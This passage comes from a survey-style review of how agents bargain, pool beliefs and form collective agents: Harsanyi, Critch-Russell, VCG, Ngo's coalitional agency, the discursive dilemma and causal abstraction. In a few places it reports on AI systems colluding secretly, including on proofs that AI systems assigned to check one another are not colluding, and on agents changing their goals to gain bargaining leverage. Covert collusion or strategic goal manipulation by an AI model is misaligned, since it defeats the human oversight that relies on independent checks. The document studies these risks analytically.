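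Ngo accepts much of this in theory but objects that such deals are fragile. In the bakery example, each person has a reason to lie about the cost of supplying them, and the one who gets nothing has a reason to back out. An ally of Alice could also offer the joint agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, diverting Bob's share to her.

### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members agree on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that when two members disagree about them, maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can leave both worse off.

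In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Whatever the colour, each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Splitting the cake equally gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer betting on the colour to splitting the cake.

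A robot with fixed weights cannot settle this bet, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below 1/3, and splits it if her weight is in between. So no fixed weight gives both of them 27.

Critch and Russell work out what the robot should do instead. If it can randomise among policies, a Pareto-optimal policy must maximise w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂] for some initial weights, where each expectation uses that member's own beliefs. This total is a sum over the observations o that the robot might make:

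Σₒ (w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂ | o]).

The robot can choose a separate response to each observation, so it should maximise each bracket separately. After observing o, it therefore multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to o. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1 again.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.3.

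| | Alice's weight | Bob's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast is tested | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After rain | 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 | 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 |
| After a dry day | 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 | 0.35/0.4 = 0.875 |

In the cake example, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so she gets all of it. If the members share beliefs, their weights never change, and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

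The robot uses the same calculation as Bayes' rule, but to decide whose wishes matter more. Critch noted in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) that a person who acted this way for several combinations of beliefs and values might feel that they were learning the answer to a moral question from evidence about the world.

The weights can shift drastically. If Alice and Bob make the same forecasts for ten independent days and it rains every day, Bob's weight falls below 0.002 per cent. He agreed to this because he thought ten rainy days in a row very unlikely, but he now has almost nothing to lose by breaking the agreement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the members must remain willing to honour it after the bets are settled.

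The result also assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she may want to learn from him instead of betting against him, perhaps in exchange for some of her weight. Pareto-optimality doesn't guarantee that everyone will join, because a robot that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal. Bob would compare any proposal with what he could get on his own. Critch hoped that better terms for sharing a powerful AI system would give countries less reason to race to build their own.

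### Getting members to report honestly

A joint agent usually has to ask its members what they believe and want. Under a weighted sum of utilities, Bob can gain by exaggerating how much he cares. He might also overstate what he could get without an agreement, so that Alice offers him a larger weight. A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by reporting or acting honestly.

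Ngo's example is the rule that one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. The cutter can guarantee themselves a piece they value at half the cake, and neither person needs to trust what the other says they like. But the rule does not always reward honesty. If Alice is cutting and knows that Bob wants only the icing, she can cut a small piece with most of the icing and keep the larger one.

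The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism* makes honesty the best policy in a much wider range of decisions, provided the participants can make payments. Each reports how much every option is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the option with the highest total. Each participant then pays for the loss that their presence imposes on the rest. If a* is the chosen option and vⱼ(a) is the value that participant j reports for option a, participant i pays

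maxₐ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*).

Suppose a robot has time either to clean the kitchen, which is worth $50 to Alice and nothing to Bob, or to tend the garden, which is worth $30 to Bob and nothing to Alice. If both report these values honestly, the robot cleans the kitchen. Alice pays $30, because Bob would have got $30 worth of gardening without her. Bob pays nothing, because Alice would have got a clean kitchen with or without him.

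| Alice's report for the kitchen | Bob's report for the garden | Robot's task | Alice's net gain | Bob's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (honest) | 30 (honest) | Kitchen | 50 − 30 = 20 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 (honest) | Kitchen | 50 − 30 = 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 (honest) | Garden | 0 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| 50 (honest) | 60 | Garden | 0 | 30 − 50 = −20 |

Exaggerating doesn't help Alice, because her payment depends only on Bob's report. Understating could lose her the kitchen. If Bob exaggerates enough to win, he pays 50 dollars for something worth 30 to him. In general, a participant's net gain equals the total value to everyone, minus an amount that their own report cannot affect. Each participant therefore wants the mechanism to maximise the true total, which it does if they are honest.

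The payments have to go to an outsider. If Bob received Alice's payment, he could report 49 instead of 30 and collect 49 dollars.

Participants can also cheat together. Suppose Carol joins them, and she and Bob each value the garden at 10 dollars. If both report 100, the robot tends the garden, and neither pays anything because the other's report alone would outweigh Alice's 50. This would be a serious weakness among AI systems that can coordinate secretly.

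### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's proposal, *coalitional agency*, applies these ideas inside a single agent as well as to groups. He suggests that agents consist of subagents (fairly consistent clusters of beliefs and goals) that both cooperate and compete, and that may contain smaller subagents. He wants a theory that works at every scale, from the parts of a mind to companies and countries.

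Ngo starts from two existing theories. He thinks the first, expected-utility theory, does not explain how agents form new concepts or why they often rely on habits learned by trial and error. The second, *active inference*, is a theory from neuroscience in which a brain constantly predicts what it will perceive. Some predictions are so rigid that the agent acts to make them true instead of revising them, and these serve as its goals. Ngo thinks active inference does not explain how goals bargain or compete with each other, so he adds three mechanisms.

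An agent can use a prediction market to combine its subagents' beliefs. If it instead averages their forecasts and gives more weight to confident ones, each subagent has a reason to misstate its confidence. In a market, subagents make money by correcting prices they believe are wrong. They can specialise in different subjects and profit from inconsistencies, as the traders in a logical inductor do.

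A trader can profit by predicting one part of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over all of it. Subagents therefore bid for the right to act, and the winner receives the resulting reward, as in the auction that selects a BRIA's actions.

A market in values would have no way to settle its bets, because no observation shows which values are correct. Ngo suggests combining values with a random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

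A random ballot can encourage compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob have one vote each. Each gets 1 if their own favourite wins and 0 if the other's does, while a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5, so both gain by agreeing to vote for the compromise. Ngo expects pairs of subagents to make such deals, then pairs of pairs, gradually forming larger coalitions.

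However, these deals need enforcement:

| | Bob votes for the compromise | Bob votes for his favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice votes for the compromise** | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.35, 0.85 |
| **Alice votes for her favourite** | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which voting for one's own favourite counts as defecting. Ngo also notes that voters have a reason to start with extreme demands to win larger concessions.

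### How much of the proposal is formal

Ngo's central conjecture, the *coalitional agency hypothesis*, is that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at something like this combination of mechanisms. They would bargain over a procedure because nobody can list every decision the group will face. If the conjecture is true, market prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs and vote results as its goals.

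Nobody has proved the conjecture or stated it precisely. Ngo cites Critch's result as support, since members who bet their influence on their forecasts are already running a kind of prediction market. This support is limited because Critch assumes that members know each other's beliefs, and his method doesn't give them a reason to report honestly.

In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo called the idea "currently all speculative and vague". That version assumes that goals can act like subagents that try to preserve themselves, that these subagents bargain with a desire to make the goals more systematic, and that outside incentives don't dominate the result. Ngo asks what would make a bargain between subagents binding, since later versions of an agent may be under great pressure to break promises that less informed versions made. He also worries that an agent could become as dysfunctional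 as an old organisation if too many subagents had a say in every decision.

The post considers the implications for alignment. An AI system whose goals had enough bargaining power might resist becoming a maximiser of one simple quantity. A subagent that shared human values might also gain influence just because it could warn people about the other subagents.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a precise answer to the narrower question of whether agents can pool their probabilities in a way that benefits all of them. It scores how good an outcome is for an agent by the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it. An agent benefits if its expected score is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

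A weighted average of the members' probabilities can never make all of them gain. It amounts to choosing one member at random and adopting that member's beliefs. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible outcomes, this cannot make every member gain either. A member gains only if the pool gives the outcome that member considers more likely a higher probability than the member does, and a pool that lies between two members' probabilities cannot do this for both.

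With three or more outcomes, every member can gain from pooling. Suppose Alice gives three outcomes probabilities of 7, 3 and 90 per cent, while Bob gives them 3, 7 and 90. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are about 4.6, 4.6 and 90.8 per cent. Each member's expected score rises from about −0.386 to −0.381, because the pool gives more probability to the outcome they both consider most likely. The theorem shows that such groups exist, but not that subagents would form them by bargaining.

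### Whether a coalition becomes one maximiser

A defender of the single-agent ideal challenged Ngo's view. If every agent consisted of subagents, the division would never end. The critic also pointed to capable agents with no obvious subagents, such as chess engines that search for good moves using a fixed formula for evaluating positions. An approximation of AIXI has learned a variety of games from scratch while keeping its beliefs and rewards separate. The critic accepted that subagents may be useful parts, but argued that evolution or training would keep them only if they helped the whole agent form accurate beliefs and achieve its goals.

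The critic's example was the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms, each specialised for floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing. They cooperate so closely that a casual observer mistakes the colony for a single jellyfish. On this view, a successful coalition ends up behaving like one agent, so describing it as a coalition does little to help predict what it will do.

Ngo replied that the division stops at subagents with very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He was willing to call these utility maximisers of limited scope. He agreed that coalitions and ideal maximisers would behave alike if both were close to perfect, but thought this would apply only to agents that could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan a game. In his view, less capable agents need a way for one subagent to object to another's clever plan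 even if it cannot find the error in it. The critic remained unconvinced by coalitional agency, but later came to doubt that Bayesian reasoning was a complete theory of intelligence, because an embedded agent's hypotheses may never include the true world.

They also disagreed about whether coalitions are stable. The critic suggested that bargaining subagents might simply pick a leader at random, who would then act as an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answered that this would be far from Pareto-optimal. That depends on the members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and a randomly chosen leader would take all of it. If their utilities equal their shares, each has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as from an equal split. If their utilities are the square roots of their shares, each still expects 0.5 from a random leader but would get about 0.71 from an equal split.

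Another critic argued that the members would instead build a maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities, since any agreement that was not Pareto-optimal would leave gains that all of them could share. Ngo objected that they may have no safe way to build it. A member given power over all the decisions could consider the others' wishes at first, but it would have no reason to continue. The members may therefore prefer to each keep some power and accept some inefficiency, as democratic countries do.

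AI systems might be able to solve this problem of trust. Dai pointed to a proposal by Tim Freeman in which two systems jointly supervise the construction of a successor, check its code and hand it their resources. Ngo replied that this works only if the system's goals are explicit in its code, which they are not in a neural network. A system could also change its goals before the merger to get better terms, for instance by making itself truly furious at receiving less cake. Dai suggested basing the terms on records of how each system was trained, so that late changes would not count.

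Dai warned that if such mergers become practical, people and AI systems with complicated values might rush to adopt simple, explicit goals to join a winning coalition, before they understood what they wanted. Ngo agreed that legible goals make mergers easier. For example, companies can combine because each aims mainly at profit, and royal marriages could once unite countries because the rulers' interests stood in for those of their people. Ngo was more hopeful than Dai because he thought few agents would want their goals simplified, so most would have a reason to cooperate to prevent it.

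## When a group can be treated as an agent

Agents that combine their votes or bids do not necessarily become one agent. People say a company wants a larger market share or a country fears its neighbour, but philosophers disagree about whether such statements can be literally true. The question matters for AI safety because a network of simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has.

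### Beliefs, goals and action

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for being an agent, based on a 2011 book List wrote with Philip Pettit. An agent has beliefs, which are states that represent how things are, and goals, which are states that represent how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. These conditions don't require a brain, so a firm could meet them with sales figures, a business plan and staff who carry the plan out.

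List applies a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which something passes if treating it as though it had beliefs and goals helps to explain and predict what it does. The pedestrians on a street fail the test. Workers on strike may share an aim without forming a group agent, because the individual workers remain the agents. Firms and states are better candidates. Economists model firms as rational profit-maximisers, and List notes that a firm may fit this model better than any human being does. He argues that if scientists cannot explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, they have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, the same kind of reason physicists have to believe in gravity.

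### The discursive dilemma

A rational agent's beliefs should be consistent, but a group's beliefs can be inconsistent even if each member's are consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
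|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 2** | No | Yes | No |
| **Judge 3** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. In another of their examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so a majority accepts each premise even though all three oppose the sacrifice.

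List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that take any consistent set of individual judgements as input and treat all members alike and all statements alike. No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements will be complete, consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted).

The court example shows why. Exactly two judges support each of three statements: "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both". A procedure that treats all judges alike and all statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, rejecting the third commits it to accepting that there was both a valid contract and a breach, which contradicts its rejection of the first two. A similar pattern of votes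 exists for any group of two or more.

A group can escape the dilemma by giving up one of the requirements:

- It can vote only on the premises and let logic settle the conclusion. The court then finds the defendant liable, against the view of two of its judges.
- It can give one member the authority to decide.
- It can leave some questions open by accepting only statements with very large majorities. With three statements, List and Pettit's safe threshold is anything above two-thirds, so this court would decide nothing.
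- Its members can discuss the case until their views line up from left to right, so that the supporters of each statement are all on one side of its opponents. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle.

### The individualist reply

If a group votes on premises, nobody can predict its conclusion just by counting its members' views on it. The employees, for example, would adopt a sacrifice that all of them oppose. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit concluded that a rational group has to develop "a mind of its own".

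Individualists deny that groups can be agents. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the dispute to H. D. Lewis, who argued in 1948 that only individuals act and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Manuel Velasquez later argued that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, while groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Peter French defended corporate agency by pointing to a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules, which turn the acts of many employees into a decision of the corporation.

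Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, accepts that describing a group as one agent can be simpler but denies that this proves such an agent exists. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more simply than the movements of its particles do, yet they reduce entirely to those movements. Spiegel also offers a less dramatic interpretation of the discursive dilemma, that the members have failed to form a common view and need a better procedure.

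Strategic voting strengthens the individualist case. Suppose the court votes only on the premises, and Judge 1 cares mainly about acquitting the defendant. Judge 1 can change the verdict by falsely voting that there was no valid contract. An observer who treated the court as a single reasoner would conclude that it doubted the contract was valid, even though two of the three judges believed it was. A group can even reject a premise that all its members accept, if enough of them dislike the conclusion it supports.

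Both sides agree that groups consist only of individuals and the way they are organised, so the dispute is partly about what it means for something to exist. Someone who wants to predict how a group of AI systems will behave can set that question aside and ask when modelling the group as a single agent gives the right predictions.

### Groups and members as the same type of object

Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that researchers lack a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as a company made up of departments. He compares this to the study of conflict before game theory, when people had insights from war and board games but no common framework.

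Kulveit's main requirement is that a group and its members should be the same type of mathematical object. Voting models do not meet it because they start with agents but produce a decision, or what Kulveit calls a "contract", rather than another agent. A decision has no beliefs or goals, so it cannot be a member of a larger group.

Kulveit also wants the theory to represent goals and beliefs, and to describe conflicts between levels, such as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal or a group gains agency at its members' expense. He would like it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. The theory could also apply to a single AI system, if training produces one part that tends towards helpfulness and another that tends towards avoiding harm. Kulveit considers active inference, one of the starting points for Ngo's coalitional agency, a promising candidate because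 it represents everything as roughly the same type of thing, a belief.

A reader of Kulveit's post responded with a toy model in which a choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin to decide, and both toss. Each player's choice can show intent, because a player may believe that the other would exploit a predictable choice. But the pair shows no collective intent, because an agent controlling both choices could do at least as well by picking its favourite outcome directly, so tossing both coins would never be its single best choice. If both players show heads instead, their choices can show both individual and collective intent.

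### An agent as something that responds rationally

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a more developed theory in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They treat a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by describing its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed. The members don't need a leader, a shared goal or any awareness of being a group.

Their definition of a single agent concerns how it would respond to changes. In their models, every variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism of a decision is the policy behind it. A decision-maker with policy s is an agent with utility function U if, for every setting c of the other mechanisms and every alternative policy s′,

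E(U | s, c) ≥ E(U | s′, c),

where s may depend on c. In other words, the policy must be a best response in all circumstances, including those that never arise. A shop that makes the highest possible profit at today's costs is not a profit-maximiser in this sense if it would keep the same prices after its costs doubled.

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value makes any behaviour optimal, so even a stone would be an agent under this definition. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms.

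### Abstractions that survive interventions

To decide whether a group is an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare two models. The detailed model V contains all the members, and the simple model V* may contain a single agent in their place. One map, τ, translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones. Another, ω, translates interventions, which are changes that somebody makes to the mechanisms from outside. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

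P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)).

Suppose the detailed model describes all the employees of a company, and the simple model contains one profit-maximiser who sets a price. An analyst can raise the cost of materials in the detailed model and work out how the employees react and what price results, or raise the same cost in the simple model and calculate the price that maximises profit. If the company is a collective agent, both methods give the same price. A model that only matched the company's past prices might fail this test, since it could be wrong about what happens when costs change.

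The main example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design in machine learning. The actor's objective is to choose actions that get the highest score from the critic, and the critic's is to predict accurately the reward that each action will bring, so neither part aims to maximise reward.

In the version they analyse, the actor has two actions, A and B, and each leads to one of two states with some probability. Suppose A leads to the second state 20 per cent of the time and B 70 per cent of the time. A reward follows with probability 0.1 in one state and 0.9 in the other.

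| More rewarding state | Critic's prediction for A | Critic's prediction for B | Actor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.26 | 0.66 | B |
| First | 0.74 | 0.34 | A |

When the rewards change, the critic's predictions change, and the actor switches to the action that brings more reward. A single agent that maximised reward directly would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities, so a model with one reward-maximising agent is a valid abstraction.

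Modelling the actor and critic as a single agent solves a puzzle about incentives. Under a standard method for analysing single agents, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have a reason to influence the state, although the system as a whole behaves as if it did. Earlier researchers had suggested this model but had not justified it. The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are accurate. The single-agent model also leaves out the critic, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic.

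Two agents with the same goal may still not form a collective agent. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1, and each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. But two separate agents can get stuck at 0, as the agents in the service-quality game could get stuck at 3 without the bonus. Modeling them as one agent can therefore give the wrong prediction. They do form a collective agent if each assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt to its choice. So whether a group is an agent can depend on how its members reason about one another.

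### Ruling out a collective agent

People who rely on AI systems to check one another would like proof that the systems cannot act together as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. A part of the simple model cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

1. For every setting of the simple model's mechanisms, some intervention in the detailed model produces it.
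2. The corresponding members all have fixed policies, which stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
3. The simple model preserves every distinction in the information that this part responds to.

Without the last condition, a group with a fixed policy could appear to adapt. Suppose delivery robots always work in rain and never in snow, and the simple model records both as "bad weather". If snow becomes more common, the robots work less often in bad weather, which looks like a change of policy even though no robot has changed its rule.

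The theorem covers only simple cases, in which members have fixed policies. These members can react to what they observe, but they cannot adjust their policies when the consequences of their actions change. The theorem therefore does not cover AI systems that keep learning from their rewards, which are the ones most likely to develop a common goal unexpectedly. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that stronger results could help show that AI systems assigned to argue against each other are not colluding.

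### Five simulated countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a one-agent model predicts groups that make decisions in different ways. They simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country emits q and all the countries together emit Q, each of its citizens has a utility of

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. The a-term is the benefit of polluting, and the other terms are its local and global costs. The simulated interventions reduced a for some citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might.

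The simple model replaces each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility has the same form, with national values A, B and D. In equilibrium, each country then emits

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

For example, suppose A/B is 10 and D/B is 0.1 in all five countries, so each emits about 3.33. If a campaign lowers A/B to 8 in one country, its emissions fall to 2.4, while the other four each raise theirs to 3.4 because total pollution has fallen. A good one-agent model should predict both effects.

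Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the national values, then tested its predictions on 500 new ones. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the emissions expected without intervention.

| How each country decides | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Reduction in error |
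|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the differences come from the decision procedures. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism maximises the sum of the citizens' utilities, which is exactly the form the simple model assumes. The country is therefore an agent of this kind, and the remaining error comes from the neural network's estimates.

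The result for median voting is more informative because no such guarantee exists, but it is still not very surprising. Every citizen's utility has the assumed form, so a country that follows its median citizen will behave much like an agent with such a utility.

Under the random dictator procedure, the country adopts the preferences of one citizen picked at random. Each dictator is a coherent agent, but the next one may want something different. The one-agent model predicts a single level of pollution for each country, so it cannot anticipate which citizen will be picked. A model that predicted the range of likely outcomes might do better. Still, the result suggests a problem for Ngo's proposal to combine values by random ballot, because a group that decides this way may be hard to predict as one agent unless its members first agree on a compromise.

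Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept that favours simplicity over realism. Citizens' preferences varied within narrow ranges, and the interventions were small. The model assumes that interventions change only A/B and not D/B, which is known to hold only for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. It also assumes that the countries have already reached an equilibrium, so it cannot describe groups whose members are still learning or whose behaviour moves in cycles. Finally, each country votes on a single number. The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes on several connected questions, as real governments do, so the simulation leaves out one of the main obstacles to group agency.

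The theory meets Kulveit's main requirement, because the citizens and the country both have utility functions and a country could be a member of a larger group. But it does not meet all of Kulveit's requirements, because the simple model replaces the citizens with the country and so cannot describe a conflict between the two.

### One theory for every scale

In *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, Hallgren (2025) argues that cells, ant colonies, markets and democracies all raise the same question of how simple parts come to pursue a common goal. When a salamander loses a leg, the cells at the wound build a new one of the right size and shape, although no cell has a plan of a leg. Hallgren thinks understanding one such case might help explain the others.

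A theory that covers all these cases may count too many things as agents. One proposal identifies an agent by its *Markov blanket*, a boundary through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. Hallgren points out that cells, organs and whole animals all have such boundaries, so this criterion does not determine which of them are agents.

A general theory may also omit what is particular to human institutions. Evolution can explain why ants in a colony cooperate, since they survive or die out together, but it less easily explains how millions of unrelated people run a country. Spiegel draws on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that early humans learned to pursue shared goals and later developed norms that apply to everyone in a culture, including strangers. According to Tomasello, chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together coordinate their movements, but each wants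 the prey for itself. People who hunt together share an aim, and each understands what anyone in a given role ought to do.

Norms affect whether a group behaves like an agent. If judges consider it wrong to misreport their views, a court that votes on premises will reason consistently from what most of them believe. If they care only about the outcome, the same procedure gives the verdict most of them wanted. Jørgensen and colleagues could represent this difference by giving the judges different utility functions, but their theory does not explain why judges develop one set of preferences rather than the other.

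## Institutions for artificial agents and the evidence so far

A norm against misreporting changes how a court behaves by changing what the judges want, but rules can also change agents' behaviour while their preferences stay the same. For example, if an authority fines every defector 1.5 points in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting yields 1.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector. Cooperating still yields 2 and 0, so it becomes the dominant strategy.

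An institution here is a set of rules that determines who sees what, who can make binding commitments and who is liable for harm. Readable bylaws and partly transparent programs change what players can see and commit to. Fines make players liable for harm, but they work only if the authority can detect defection and collect the money, and if the players mind losing it. These conditions may not hold for artificial agents.

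### Pricing the harm that agents cause one another

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism to agents that learn and plan over many steps. At each step:

1. Every agent reports how much each possible joint action is worth to it.
2. The mechanism selects the joint action with the highest total.
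3. Each agent receives whatever reward the action brings it.
4. Each agent pays the difference between the most the others could have had without it and what they have now.

An agent's report has to include the future rewards it expects, minus its future payments. Suppose a factory can make one perishable item today and one tomorrow. Alice values an item at 100 and Bob at 80, and each wants only one. Carol, who values an item at 60, arrives tomorrow. If Alice gets today's item, Bob will have to outbid Carol tomorrow and pay 60, which leaves him a net gain of 20. Getting today's item is therefore worth 60 more to him than waiting, so Alice pays 60 today. If Bob gets today's item instead, he pays 60 today and Alice pays 60 tomorrow. In both cases Alice nets 40 and Bob nets 20.

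For a single decision, honesty is each participant's best policy whatever the others report. Here, Ng and colleagues prove only that honesty is best if everyone else is honest too and all the agents plan in the same way. In one of their examples, two agents stand at a tunnel that leads to a treasure worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first enters and pays 90. But the first agent might foresee this payment and report 10, its net gain, while the second still reports 90. The second then enters and pays 10, although the treasure is worth less to it. An agent that plans only 50 steps ahead would report 0 for a treasure 100 steps away.

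Ng and colleagues also simulated two oil refineries that bid for permits to emit greenhouse gases. Each can make up to 100 million litres of fuel a day at a profit of 20 cents a litre, and the second emits twice as much per litre as the first. If pollution is free, both run at full capacity and emit about 303,000 tons a day. In the simulation, an authority instead sells 15,000 one-ton permits in five lots, and the winner of each lot pays the other refinery's bid.

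| How the refineries bid | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| Each bids what the lot is worth to it | about $750 |
| Each learns to maximise its own profit | about $100 |
| Both learn to maximise their joint profit | 0 |
| Each learns to raise its own profit and lower the other's | about $550 |

The learners were simple Q-learners that observed only how many permits each refinery held, and they never communicated. As expected, the price collapsed when both refineries maximised joint profit. The second row is more worrying because each refinery maximised only its own profit, and the price still fell by more than four-fifths.

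The cap on pollution held despite the collusion. The joint profit of $19.49 million corresponds to about 97 million litres of fuel, the same output as under honest bidding, so the refineries gained at the permit seller's expense without polluting more. This suggests that a limit on total harm may be more robust than a price, because the limit doesn't depend on honest bids.

Ng and colleagues apply the idea to a machine whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. As it uses up more resources, other agents value stopping it more and eventually outbid it. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that this fails if one agent's interests outweigh everyone else's combined, and they see no way to impose the mechanism on powerful agents outside platforms built for it.

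### Mediating the choice of agents

An institution can also act before the agents meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* treats the owners' choice of agents as a game. In its first example, two owners deploy agents to bargain over a contract. The first owner chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to add a market-price lookup tool, which shifts bargaining power in its favour. Each cell of the table lists the first owner's payoff first.

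| Second owner's choice | First owner chooses strong | First owner chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Cheap, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Strong, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Cheap, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first owner's dominant strategy is the cheap model, and the second owner's is the cheap model with the tool. Each then gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. Both would do better if they used strong models without the tool, for a total of 8.14. If a mediator bans the tool, the equilibrium moves to two cheap models and a total of 8.47, the highest in the table. But the second owner then gets 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it would oppose the ban unless the first owner compensated it.

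Mediators can also promise payments, sometimes without having to make them. Suppose two owners must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. If both choose free-form language, they get 5 and 3. If both choose the structured format, they get 3 and 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises a bonus of 8 to an owner who chooses free-form language when the other does not. Free-form language is then dominant for both, so both choose it and the mediator owes nothing. This depends on both owners being rational, because if one chooses the structured format by mistake, the mediator has to pay the other.

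A mediator that knows something the agents' owners don't can influence them through what it reveals. For example, a platform may know how adventurous its users want an agent's answers to be. It can recommend a slightly different level to each owner, so that the agents match what users want on average but still differ from one another.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also built a game from data on how 13 language models bargain with one another. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both owners to some of Google's Gemini models raised the owners' total payoff by 11.26 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to be excluded, because including it created another equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. A mediator that recommended pairs of models, and gave vouchers to owners when both followed the recommendation, raised the total by 29.6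 per cent. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original total, so subtracting them in full would leave a gain of about 20 per cent.

These gains are calculated, since no owners chose models under the rules. The calculations assume that owners are rational and indifferent to risk, and that the mediator knows every payoff. The sensitivity to one Gemini model shows how much a small mistake about the payoffs could matter. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that intervention can stifle innovation and may leave some owners or suppliers worse off. A platform that sells models would also have a reason to favour its own models, whether or not this helped its customers.

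### Delegating to agents that know more

Even after the owners have chosen good agents, someone has to supervise them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the economics of delegation to a supervisor, human or artificial, that hands out subtasks. The supervisor doesn't know what sort of agent it is dealing with (*adverse selection*), much as a used-car buyer doesn't know the car's condition, and it cannot see what the agent does after taking the job (*moral hazard*).

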